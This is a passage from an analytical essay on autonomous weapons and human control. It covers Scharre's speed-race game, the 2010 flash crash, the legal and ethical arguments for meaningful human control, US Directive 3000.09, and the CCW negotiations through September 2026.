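When *a* is above 2, staying slow is better regardless. The machines would do their owner more harm than the rival's speed could.

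In the middle range, the answer to Work's question is that bad machines can spread even among states that know the machines are bad. A state in this range thinks too poorly of them to adopt them first, but if its rival does, following still gives it 2 − *a*, which is more than zero.

The most important step Scharre urged on the Pentagon in 2021 was more rigorous testing of AI systems, which would lower *a* in the game. But if better testing lowers *a* from 1.5 to 0.5, two states that were content to stay slow both go fast, and each one's payoff drops from 3 to 1.5. Scharre pairs testing with measures to keep people in effective control of combat, and the game suggests that better testing without those measures could leave both states worse off.

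Scharre expects states that fear falling behind to cut corners on testing, and he cites an example from outside AI. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the American team developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members in April 2000.

Leaders must also guess at *a*, and Scharre thinks people tend to overestimate what AI can do. He cites drivers who trusted Tesla's Autopilot too far and died. If two governments both believe *a* is 0.5 when it is really 2.5, both go fast and each ends up with minus 0.5 instead of the 3 it could have had.

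The table's most important simplification is that it deducts points from each state only for its own machines' errors, whereas a runaway exchange needs fast machines on both sides. If that danger lowers each state's score by a further 2 points when both go fast, then with *a* at 0.5 the bottom right cell falls from 1.5 to minus 0.5. Staying slow is now the better reply to a fast rival, but going fast is still the better reply to a slow one. Game theorists call this game Chicken. Each side wants to be the only fast one and can secure that position by committing first, so fear of a disaster does not by itself keep both of them slow.

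Real armed forces have been less eager than these players. In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that could fly over the horizon and search for Soviet ships on its own. The navy withdrew it in the 1990s. People familiar with the missile told Scharre that it had never been clear when to use it, since a captain who did not know where the enemy was had little reason to fire an expensive missile to look. The navy later built the X-47B, an experimental drone that landed on aircraft carriers and refuelled in the air without a pilot, but then shelved it and chose to develop a drone tanker instead. Scharre attributes this to naval pilots, who did not want a robot to take over combat flying but were happy to let it deliver fuel.

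Militaries make these decisions in peacetime, and Scharre expects that combat will ultimately show whether they were right. Drones also weaken the navy's old objection, because a drone that finds no target can return.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Scharre's main evidence that fast machines can drive each other out of control comes from the stock market. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points, and most share prices recovered within minutes. The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, published that September.

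Traders were already nervous about Greece's debt crisis, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2.32 p.m. a large investor, which Mother Jones (2010) identified as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts. These are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, put their value at more than 4 billion dollars and stressed that no single culprit had caused the crash.

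The investor used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If 20,000 contracts had changed hands in that minute, the program would try to sell 1,800. If trading doubled, it would try to sell 3,600, even if trading had doubled only because other sellers were in a hurry. The rule made some sense, because heavy trading in a calm market usually means that there are many buyers. That afternoon, however, the program sold faster as the market became more frantic.

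FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts net between 2.32 and 2.45, 13 times as many as in the same minutes on the previous three days. Those who wanted to increase their holdings bought only about 50,000. The program accounted for about 35,000 of the sales. By 28 seconds after 2.45, waiting buy orders had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning, according to the staff findings quoted in *The Flash Crash*, a journal article on high-frequency trading.

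The last drop was too quick for anyone to follow. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for CME, which runs the exchange, said the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second. An automatic safeguard called Stop Logic then halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to climb. The selling program kept selling until 2.51, even as the price rose.

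The worst trading in individual shares came after the halt, which applied only to the futures. Market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, withdrew their quotes from more than 300 securities while orders to sell kept arriving. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from 39.98 dollars at 2.46 pm to one cent at 2.49 pm, and were back at 39.51 dollars by 2.50 pm. Someone paid almost 100,000 dollars for a share in Apple. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60 per cent away from pre-crash levels.

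The five-second halt seems to have worked, although nobody can know what would have happened without it. FOW reports that some of the selling pressure eased and buyers returned. But the halt is weak evidence that time to think prevents disasters, because hardly anyone can reassess the market in five seconds. It worked mainly by interrupting the machines' reactions to each other while new buy orders came in.

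A committee advising the two regulators was satisfied with the halt but thought five seconds might be too short if real news were moving the market, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. For individual shares, the SEC moved towards stopping trading in certain stocks for five minutes if the price fell 10 per cent within five minutes. A five-minute halt gives a person time to ask why the price is falling.

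### A market has a referee

The flash war that Scharre fears could develop in partly the same way as the crash. Armies keep their algorithms secret, as trading firms do, so nobody can test beforehand how rival algorithms will interact. In his 2018 talk Scharre added that some traders learned to exploit predictable rival programs, as an enemy surely would. The selling program also did exactly what its owner had asked. Weapons on two sides could likewise escalate a clash without any malfunction, while each followed its own rules.

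The remedy is much harder to transfer, because an army can halt only its own machines. A financial regulator can impose rules on firms that would never have agreed to them among themselves, but states have no authority above them to do this. As Scharre put it in 2018, "There is no referee to call time-out in war." In his 2021 article, he concludes that any such restraint would have to come from the states themselves.

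One-sided pauses can make things worse, as they did in the crash. Each market maker protected itself by withdrawing, but together they left sellers with almost no buyers, and prices collapsed further. The halt in the futures market, which applied to everyone, did not have this effect. A ship that suspended its defences while missiles were in the air would be worse off than the market makers, who could at least leave. Suspending its own attacks would be different, because the other side would then have less to react to.

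Markets also have ways to recover that war lacks. A falling price eventually attracts buyers, because a share at one cent is a bargain, whereas sinking a ship is more likely to provoke retaliation. The exchanges could also cancel the worst trades afterwards.

War is safer than trading in one respect, because weapons and troops take time to move. Scharre said in 2018 that flash wars between physical weapons were "probably not that plausible", since robots would clash slowly enough for people to at least begin to react. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that missiles might need 20 minutes to arrive, an exchange of salvos might take several hours, and even a very fast invasion would take days. That would give a government time to respond. The larger danger on this timetable is a burst of fighting that lasts a few minutes and causes losses that make it hard for leaders to back down.

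Cyberspace has no such brake, and Scharre thinks the risk is real there. Programs can interact in milliseconds, as they do in trading. He described a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which computers searched software for flaws, repaired the ones in their own networks and attacked the ones in their opponents'. The Pentagon was already using technology from the winning company to protect its systems. Scharre disagrees with some military leaders who see cyberspace as the place to automate without much worry, because so much of civilian life, including the supply of food to cities, depends on the internet.

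### What Scharre would leave to machines

Scharre accepts machine control for narrow tasks such as the close defence of ships, bases and vehicles. He notes, however, that militaries have seldom used the fully automatic modes of these systems in combat, so their good record rests on limited experience. He also takes seriously the argument that AI could help a military that wants to spare civilians do so, as guided bombs did compared with the bombing of whole cities in the Second World War. But he worries that machine control could spread from the defence of one ship to the whole front.

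In the interview he estimated that this growth would bring isolated uses of autonomous weapons over the next five to ten years, small swarms within 15 to 20, and something like hyperwar perhaps in 30 or 40, with cyberspace well ahead of the rest. But he also said that AI had kept surprising him, and that things he had once expected by about 2040 were already happening. The battlefield developments could likewise come sooner than he predicted, although he thinks the main obstacle is how slowly armies change, and better software does little to speed that up.

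Scharre admits he has no solution for stopping the race. He finds a speed limit on warfare appealing but does not know how anyone would put one into practice, and he sees no good way to call a timeout. He proposes more modest measures, such as better testing, public commitments to human control, and talks between rivals about shared dangers. These might reduce each side's fear that the other is about to go fast, the *p* in the game, but they give nobody the power to halt both sides at once.

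Scharre would therefore let machines make some decisions inside a battle, but as a priority rather than a rule, he would keep people in charge of whether the battle spreads and when it stops. This line is hard to draw in practice because a single shot can be both a tactical decision and an escalation. A drone that fires on a patrol boat may be following its orders to defend itself and also starting a war. An officer who could recognize that risk has to see the boat before the drone fires.

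## The case for meaningful human control as a legal rule

Campaigners against autonomous weapons want meaningful human control to be a legal duty that would hold even when it conflicts with acting quickly, whereas a priority of the kind Scharre wants can give way to speed. Most of their argument concerns what a person must know and be able to do. Time matters mainly because that knowledge goes out of date.

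### Article 36 and a contradiction in British policy

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy by Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told Parliament that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". Yet in 2011 his ministry had issued a doctrine note about a drone that looks for a type of target and reports it to a supervisor. Its drafters thought it would be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire based on its own sensors, and entirely legal if the system properly assessed the legal principles involved.

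Both statements can be true if "human control" means only that someone switched the drone on and told it where to go. Article 36 replied that this could not be enough, because nobody expects a weapon to operate without a person setting some of its parameters. For control to be meaningful, the people planning an attack would need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's likely effects and why a particular object was suggested as a target. A person would have to take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would also have to answer for the result.

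Article 36 wanted meaningful human control over each individual attack. One attack may involve several objects, but in the group's view control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need their own timely consideration. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* (2014), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warned early on that the phrase was spreading without the words "over individual attacks". Speakers could therefore mean control over the weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. A captain who can switch off a gun, for example, controls the weapon but may have no say in what it shoots next.

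Campaigners also built the phrase into their definition of the weapons they wanted to ban. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), defines fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Under that definition, banning the weapons is the same as requiring the control, and the scope of the ban depends on what counts as "meaningful".

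### Information, action and the moment of launch

Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford, and Richard Moyes, the managing partner of Article 36, tried to define "meaningful" for diplomats meeting in Geneva. Their paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), began from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding what is going on, does not control the weapon in any substantive sense.

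They then listed what increases human control over any technology. The machine should be predictable and reliable, and transparent enough for its operator to find out why it did something. The user needs accurate information about the intended result, the machine and the surroundings. People must be able to act in time, and someone must be accountable afterwards.

Roff and Moyes ask that the user start the machine while the information behind the decision is still relevant, and that there be some means of timely intervention afterward. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. Nobody can react in a picosecond (a trillionth of a second), so they allow another system or process to intervene. An automatic halt like the one in the futures market would count.

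A year earlier, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) had approached the phrase more warily in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, by looking at how people control existing weapons. In one of their examples, a fighter pilot has only seconds to decide whether to shoot at an enemy aircraft too far away to see. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers, and a computer then guides the missile. Horowitz and Scharre still count this as meaningful human control, and a definition that excluded it would also exclude much of modern air combat.

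They drew three components of meaningful human control from existing practice. The first is that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon. The second is that they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to make sure that their action is lawful. The third is that the weapon has been designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that they can control it effectively. None of these sets a minimum time for the decision. Presumably the pilot can decide in seconds because years of training and a briefing before take-off have already provided most of the necessary preparation.

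Horowitz and Scharre also noticed that people wanted meaningful human control for different reasons. Some saw it as a principle for designing and using weapons to comply with the existing laws of war. Others wanted a new requirement that would make a weapon illegal if people did not control it well enough, even if it met every existing rule. Horowitz and Scharre report three problems that might remain for the new requirement to solve. Nobody may be accountable if a malfunctioning weapon strikes the wrong target. People may cease to be morally responsible for judgements that only a moral agent should make. And a weapon that is lawful when it works may be dangerous when it fails, because it could go on to attack many wrong targets.

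The two men did not endorse the concept. A month later CNAS (2015), the think tank that had published their primer, told governments that its analysis did not settle whether the concept was useful or whether they should adopt it.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) take their theory from the philosophy of free will, in particular the idea of guidance control. Roughly, a person has guidance control over an action if she would have acted differently given a good reason to. They turn this into a "tracking" condition for machines, which requires that the system be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. They add a "tracing" condition, which requires that one can always trace the outcome back to at least one human in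 the chain of design and operation.

The Harpy drone shows how the conditions work. Suppose a commander sends one over a desert for two hours to hunt for air-defence radars. She wants to clear a path for her own aircraft, spare civilians and call off the attack if the war stops. The drone responds to radar signals and very little else. In the desert that is almost enough to meet her aims, because a signal is good evidence of an enemy battery and nobody lives nearby.

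Now suppose the search area includes a town, and the enemy parks a radar beside a school. The commander would no longer want the attack, but the drone cannot detect the school, so it dives. The drone has worked as its makers intended, but it has failed the tracking condition. The Harpy in Scharre's example, which flies on after a ceasefire, fails it too. The commander could restore tracking by adding a camera and a data link, so that someone can call off the dive, or by keeping the drone over desert with no town in it.

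To apply the tracing condition, one examines the decisions that led to the deaths. Engineers chose which signals count as an enemy radar, someone certified the drone, and the commander chose where and when it would operate. If she knew that the drone could not detect a school and sent it over the town anyway, the deaths trace back to her. If the manufacturer had assured her that it could, they trace back to the manufacturer. Tracing is harder when everyone did a reasonable job but nobody understood how the parts would behave together. The deaths then trace back to no one, which is the accountability gap that worried the campaigners Horowitz and Scharre describe.

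A weapon can meet one condition and fail the other. If a commander knowingly sends the Harpy over the town, responsibility can clearly be traced to her, but the school still has no effect on what the drone does. A drone that had learned to avoid schools in a way none of its makers could explain might act in line with her reasons, yet leave nobody answerable if it failed.

Neither condition requires a person at the controls when the drone dives. An officer who approves every strike on a screen but knows nothing about the targets could fail both.

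### What the laws of war ask of an attacker

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote the laws of war, makes the fullest legal argument for human control in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). The paper starts from the fact that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know the exact target, time or place of the strike. Yet the laws of war require the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks to judge each attack in its context.

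The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Whether a person may be attacked can depend on what he intends. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base during a war. If he does it for personal gain, he keeps his protection, but if he is helping the enemy, soldiers may attack him for as long as he does so. Surrender can be just as ambiguous. France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to talk. A sensor may have trouble distinguishing a soldier laying down a rifle from one about to shoulder it. The ICRC adds that releasing swarms unable to recognise surrender or injury could amount to denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

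Tanks, warships and other objects that are military by nature are easier to classify as targets. A hotel is a target only while troops are using it, and a civilian car only while it is carrying soldiers to the front. A weapon designed to find utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over may instead find similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Both the harm and the advantage depend on when the attack happens. Destroying a radar is worth more an hour before an air raid than an hour after it, and the harm depends on who is nearby at the time. A commander who does not know which radar her drone will find cannot estimate either. However, if several drones attack radars as part of one raid on an air-defence system, the ICRC allows her to judge the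 advantage of each strike in light of the whole raid.

The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets, keep civilian harm low and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The duty to call off an attack continues after launch, so instructions issued beforehand are not enough by themselves.

Part of this case depends on the state of technology. The ICRC's claim that only people can reliably recognise surrender is about weapons that compare sensor readings with a general profile, and better machines might weaken that claim. But the person who activates an autonomous weapon would still not know the particulars of the attack, and the duties would still fall on that person.

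### How long a judgement lasts

The ICRC concludes that before activating the weapon, a commander must judge every strike it could make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. Lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins. The ICRC holds that it begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a person needs to act. It draws a comparison with the rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment someone lays them.

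The commander may have all morning to think before she activates the weapon, but the facts she relied on may no longer be true when it strikes.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how fast that can happen. Suppose an officer wants to release a drone that attacks one type of military truck. She has confirmed that no civilian truck in the area looks like it, but on average one drives in every ten hours, at random. The chance that her finding still holds after *t* hours is:

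*e*^(−*t*/10)

The chance is 95 per cent after half an hour and 78 per cent after two and a half hours. If she doubles the area, civilian trucks arrive twice as often, and the chance after two and a half hours falls to 61 per cent.

Thinking for longer would not help her much. If she spends ten more minutes on the same pictures, they will be ten minutes older when the drone sets off, and the chance that her finding is still true after the half-hour flight drops from 95 to about 94 per cent. Shortening the flight or shrinking the area would help far more. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper published by the US Air Force's Air University, accordingly includes time and geography in a test of meaningful human control, along with discernment.

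However, the duty of precaution comes close to requiring time for a person to intervene. Some autonomous weapons may act too fast for anyone to stop them. The ICRC thinks an attacker may have to use a different weapon if doing so is feasible and would let a person step in to prevent civilian harm. Feasibility depends on military circumstances, so an army attacking a parked truck could often be expected to switch weapons, while a ship with missiles coming at it seldom could.

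Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, which sets out the ICRC's thinking, goes further and suggests that militaries may need to design and use autonomous systems at human speed. It also warns that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use.

### The ICRC's proposed rules

On 12 May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states adopt new binding rules to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal within limits, nearly all of which reduce what a commander has to foresee.

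| Limit | How it helps the person who activates the weapon |
|---|---|
| Target type, such as only objects that are military by nature | A warship will usually still be a lawful target hours later, unlike a car that soldiers have borrowed |
| Duration | Less can change before the strike |
| Area | Fewer people and vehicles can enter it, and the user can survey it properly |
| Scale | A mistaken judgement leads to fewer mistaken strikes |
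| Situation, such as only where there are no civilians | The user has little civilian harm to estimate |
| Supervision and timely deactivation | Someone can act on facts that emerge after activation |

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), divides the possible controls into controls on the weapon's parameters, controls on the environment in which people use it, and human supervision. The ICRC describes all three as ways to reduce or compensate for the unpredictability that autonomous weapons introduce.

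In its 2025 paper, the ICRC keeps the structure of its 2021 position and makes it more specific. It says that weapons that incorporate machine learning, and certain swarms, are likely to be too unpredictable to allow. It calls for a cap on the number of targets a weapon can engage, and says that a weapon nobody can supervise in real time must be able to destroy or neutralise itself. The ICRC repeats these demands in an updated edition, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), and warns of a trend towards looser constraints on where militaries may use such weapons and against which targets.

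These rules conflict with the case for speed less than one might expect. Aegis would probably remain legal in its most automatic mode, because it attacks missiles, usually far from civilians and with a crew watching. A drone that lost its radio link could keep hunting tanks in an evacuated strip of the front, as long as its behaviour was predictable and it disabled itself on time, but it could never hunt infantry. That ban would probably hamper an army more than any of the other rules, because so much fighting on land is against infantry.

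### Dignity

Much of the legal argument for banning autonomous attacks on people would weaken if machines became better than soldiers at telling combatants from civilians. The argument from dignity would remain, because it rests on the principle that nobody should be killed unless a person has made the decision. Peter Asaro, a philosopher cited by Horowitz and Scharre, derives the need for human control from rights to human dignity in the Geneva Conventions, among other documents. The ICRC objects that autonomous weapons in effect replace human decisions about life and death with sensors, software and machine processes.

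According to L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, a meeting considered the ethics of these weapons in light of the Martens Clause, an old provision that keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Humanitarian agencies objected mainly to the loss of human agency, the loss of dignity and the erosion of moral responsibility.

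Article 36 made the related argument that a machine's compliance would add nothing to the law's authority. Nobody can state exactly when civilian harm becomes excessive. People develop the rule against excessive harm by arguing over it, acting on it and reacting to what others have done. Their compliance gives the rule authority because they could have chosen not to comply. A machine would probably not have that choice, since nobody is likely to want a weapon that is free to break the law.

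Artillery is an awkward case for the argument from dignity, because a gunner who shells a trench knows nothing about the individuals in it. Defenders can answer that someone at least decided to shell that trench at that time, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon chooses only a target profile and an area. This difference is real but fairly small, and it would matter little to a bystander whom a more accurate machine would not have hit. If machines killed half as many civilians, a rule that people must decide would lead to more civilian deaths, and an appeal to dignity does not show that those deaths are justified.

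The dignity argument supports a pause before every killing more directly than the laws of war do. If each person is owed someone's consideration before being killed, a two-second approval hardly provides it.

### Whether the term is too vague

Horowitz and Scharre feared that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" would become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" and make the problem look solved. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* objects more bluntly that nobody knows what the concept means in practice, and that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore how militaries operate. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who support the requirement, concede in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that even its supporters have not settled its content.

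Article 36 (2016) replied that it had always offered the term as a way to structure the debate. Roff and Moyes likewise treat "meaningful" mainly as a sign that governments still have to define the concept together, and they expect that where to draw the line will be a political choice. The laws of war already depend on words like "excessive" and "feasible", which nobody has reduced to a number.

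That comparison is fair, but armies and courts have had decades of cases to learn what "excessive" means. A new term has no such history, and the British statements of 2011 and 2013 show how easily a government can promise human control while keeping every option open. The ICRC's proposals are less open to this objection because most of them do not rely on the term. It is much easier to check whether a drone shuts down after two hours than whether its commander's control was meaningful. The proposals are still somewhat vague, since people will disagree about what counts as "sufficiently" understanding a weapon.

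### Whether existing law is enough

In March 2013 Alistair Burt, a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that existing humanitarian law was enough to regulate these weapons, so the government had no plans to call for a ban. The ICRC's own analysis lends this some support, because if the law already forbids a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific target, a treaty banning it may seem redundant.

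Article 36 replied that the British government had reason to support a new rule either way. If Britain thought that existing law ruled out fully autonomous weapons, it should support a treaty that made this explicit. If it thought that existing law allowed them, its promise never to build them was a further reason for a new rule. This argument works against a state that has made such a promise, but not against one that wants the weapons and can simply agree that they are legal.

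The ICRC relies more on disagreement among states about what existing rules require of an autonomous weapon. SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021) likewise describes parts of the question as disputed or underexplored. Each state reviews its own new weapons, and Britain, for one, does not publish the results. Two states could therefore apply the same law in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about the same drone, whereas a treaty would give them a common standard.

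The ICRC also argues from the history of weapons treaties. States restricted landmines in 1980, tightened the restrictions in 1996 and, when most of them still found these insufficient, agreed in 1997 to ban mines triggered by people. They banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in battle, and the ICRC considers such early bans the most successful. But it admits that some military powers have refused to give up landmines before their potential adversaries do. The argument that new law would clarify the rules for states that want to comply is therefore stronger than the prediction that other states would comply too.

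### Software that only recommends

The ICRC's paper on autonomous weapons leaves out decision-support systems, but the campaigners' reasoning applies to them too. In a briefing for British members of parliament, the campaign group Article 36 (2015) insisted that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". That phrase exactly describes bad decision support, including the rubber-stamping of Lavender's targets.

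A rule that covered only autonomous weapons would also be easy to evade. An army could take a weapon that selects and attacks its own targets, add a button for a soldier to approve each attack, and classify it as decision support, even if the soldier was too tired to judge the targets properly.

So the duty of meaningful control should extend to this software, though the ICRC's specific limits should not. Its ban on targeting people would make little sense for a program that helps an analyst find an enemy unit, and limits on duration matter less when someone examines each target shortly before the strike. Article 36's conditions from 2013 are easier to apply here. The officer should be able to see why the software proposed the target and how old the information is, and should be free to refuse. The law already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and a new rule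 could state what verification means when a program suggested the target. The rule need not set a number of seconds for each check, since the value of doing so depends on whether people with more time catch more errors. But it would bar a headquarters from accepting more recommendations in a day than its officers could check.

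## The case for flexible human judgement, and the Geneva negotiations

Most governments that build autonomous weapons accept that people must be accountable for what the weapons do. Several of them still resist a treaty specifying what those people must know or do before an attack, because they think the right human role depends on the weapon and the setting. The United States has written this view into its policy and defended it in Geneva, where governments negotiate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus.

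### Why one rule might not fit every weapon

A rule requiring a person to approve each attack would suit an officer watching a parked truck. It would endanger a ship under missile attack, whose crew has already decided how to respond, and would add little when a commander's drone is flying over an empty desert.

The earlier test gives rough numbers for this by comparing the harm a pause is likely to prevent (*q* × *H*) with the loss it is likely to cause (*r* × *L*). The values below are invented.

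| | *q* | *H* | *r* | *L* | *q* × *H* | *r* × *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile approaching a ship | 0.01 | 10 | 0.3 | 100 | 0.1 | 30 |
| Parked truck | 0.05 | 100 | 0.02 | 50 | 5 | 1 |

A rule that required the pause in both cases would gain 4 points on the truck and lose almost 30 on the missile. A commander free to choose could do better than any uniform rule by pausing before striking the truck and firing at the missile at once.

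But she has to estimate *q* correctly. If she thinks the pause has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing a mistake about the truck when the chance is really 5 per cent, she will value the pause at 0.5 instead of 5 and strike at once. Discretion depends on the accuracy of such estimates, and the people making them may be under orders to hurry.

The comparison is also a little unfair to campaigners, few of whom want a uniform rule. The ICRC's proposals already treat missiles, trucks and people differently. Both camps accept that the human role should vary, but they disagree about whether a treaty should specify how it varies or each military should decide for itself.

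### Directive 3000.09

The American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. Sari (2026), in a working paper on how autonomous weapons select targets, still cites the edition of 25 January 2023. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". (A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.)

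The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, American diplomats said that the right level of judgement depends on the context and can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. Judgement in this sense is also broader than control, because a commander can exercise it by deciding where, when and why to send a weapon, without steering it or approving its shots.

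The directive is more specific about engineering. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get more input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off. Testers must check that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. But the directive sets no numerical limits on the time or area of an attack, and no minimum time for human deliberation.

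Unless an exemption applies, three of the department's senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and again before it reaches the forces. They include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

Since the 2023 edition, the exemption for supervised systems that defend crewed ships, bases and vehicles has also covered those that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations. It applies only when the systems attack equipment, such as an incoming missile, and not people. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, as are autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers. An autonomous drone that hunts infantry would still need review by the senior officials.

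The directive's obvious weakness as a safeguard is that it binds only the department that wrote it. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent, though the legal review must still take place. Judging by its stated powers, the waiver board that the department created in January 2026 could set aside the whole directive.

### What governments said in September 2026

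The CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons finished three years of work in early September 2026. A week later, the treaty's members met to prepare for their review conference, and several restated their positions. Much of what follows comes from an automatic transcript of that meeting, the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Russia went furthest, saying that international law already applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence and that it saw no convincing argument for extra preventive limits. It expects the weapons to have large humanitarian advantages. It called human control an important part of obeying the law, but said states should choose its "forms and methods" themselves. Under that approach, a state would hardly ever be in breach, because it alone would decide what control means.

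In March, ThePrint reported that the United States and Russia both opposed new binding rules because they thought existing law was sufficient. The American position is more detailed and includes objections to the wording of the drafts. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States said in May 2025 that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of the laws of war. It warned that combining judgement and control into one standard would leave more room for different interpretations. It wanted the group to spell out what existing law requires and set out practical measures to help armies comply.

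India called the group's results a strong and carefully balanced foundation, but warned against stigmatising a technology that is still changing fast. It stressed that states face different security situations. It wanted the group to keep deliberating and to become a place where governments compare how they apply the agreed points at home.

China told the meeting only that it supported developing rules within the CCW, under a mandate acceptable to everyone. Its 2022 working paper for the group proposed banning "unacceptable" weapons, which it defined by five features: they are lethal, they run without human control from start to finish, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The ban seems to apply only to weapons with all five features. If so, an off switch would be enough to make a weapon acceptable, and the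 ban would cover only weapons that few armies would want.

Britain sought an approach that could win broad support. Its 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, which may mean supervising the weapon live or setting its limits in advance. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that Israel opposed binding rules in November, along with the United States and Russia.

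Austria made the main objection to leaving so much to each state. It told the September meeting that without legal clarity there would be a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which could undermine the law. India's proposal to compare national practice might reduce the confusion, but governments would choose what to disclose, and nobody could hold them to what they disclosed.

### From the December draft to the September report

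The expert group worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. (GGE stands for the group of governmental experts, and LAWS for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

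The draft then listed measures that states "should" take. A responsible chain of command would operate the weapons, and a person would assess the legal duties. Those in charge would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The weapon would not be able to significantly change its mission without human intervention. States would also make sure that someone could deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it could destroy or disable itself.

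The group adopted its final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, though the session was dated 4 September because the chair had proposed that afternoon to "stop the clock". Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what the report lost and blames Russia and the United States, among others. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) covers July's intermediate draft, and France listed gaps in the final report at the meeting a week later.

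| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Final report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Law it must serve | International law, in particular the laws of war | The laws of war only (Human Rights Watch) |
| Duration, area and number of attacks | Users should limit them | Not among the reported cuts |
| Targets | Military objects within a defined perimeter | Limit on target type gone by July (ICRC) |
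| Changes to the mission | No significant change without human intervention | Missing, according to France |
| Ability to intervene | Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction or self-deactivation | Not among the reported cuts |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed (Human Rights Watch) |
| Minimum time for human thought | None | None reported |

Negotiators fought over the change in the first row, even though it looks minor. In the new phrase, "human" describes only the judgement, and on the last day Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group to attach it to "control" as well. According to a UN transcript, Greece also preferred the older wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Italy said that people exercise this control "directly or indirectly".

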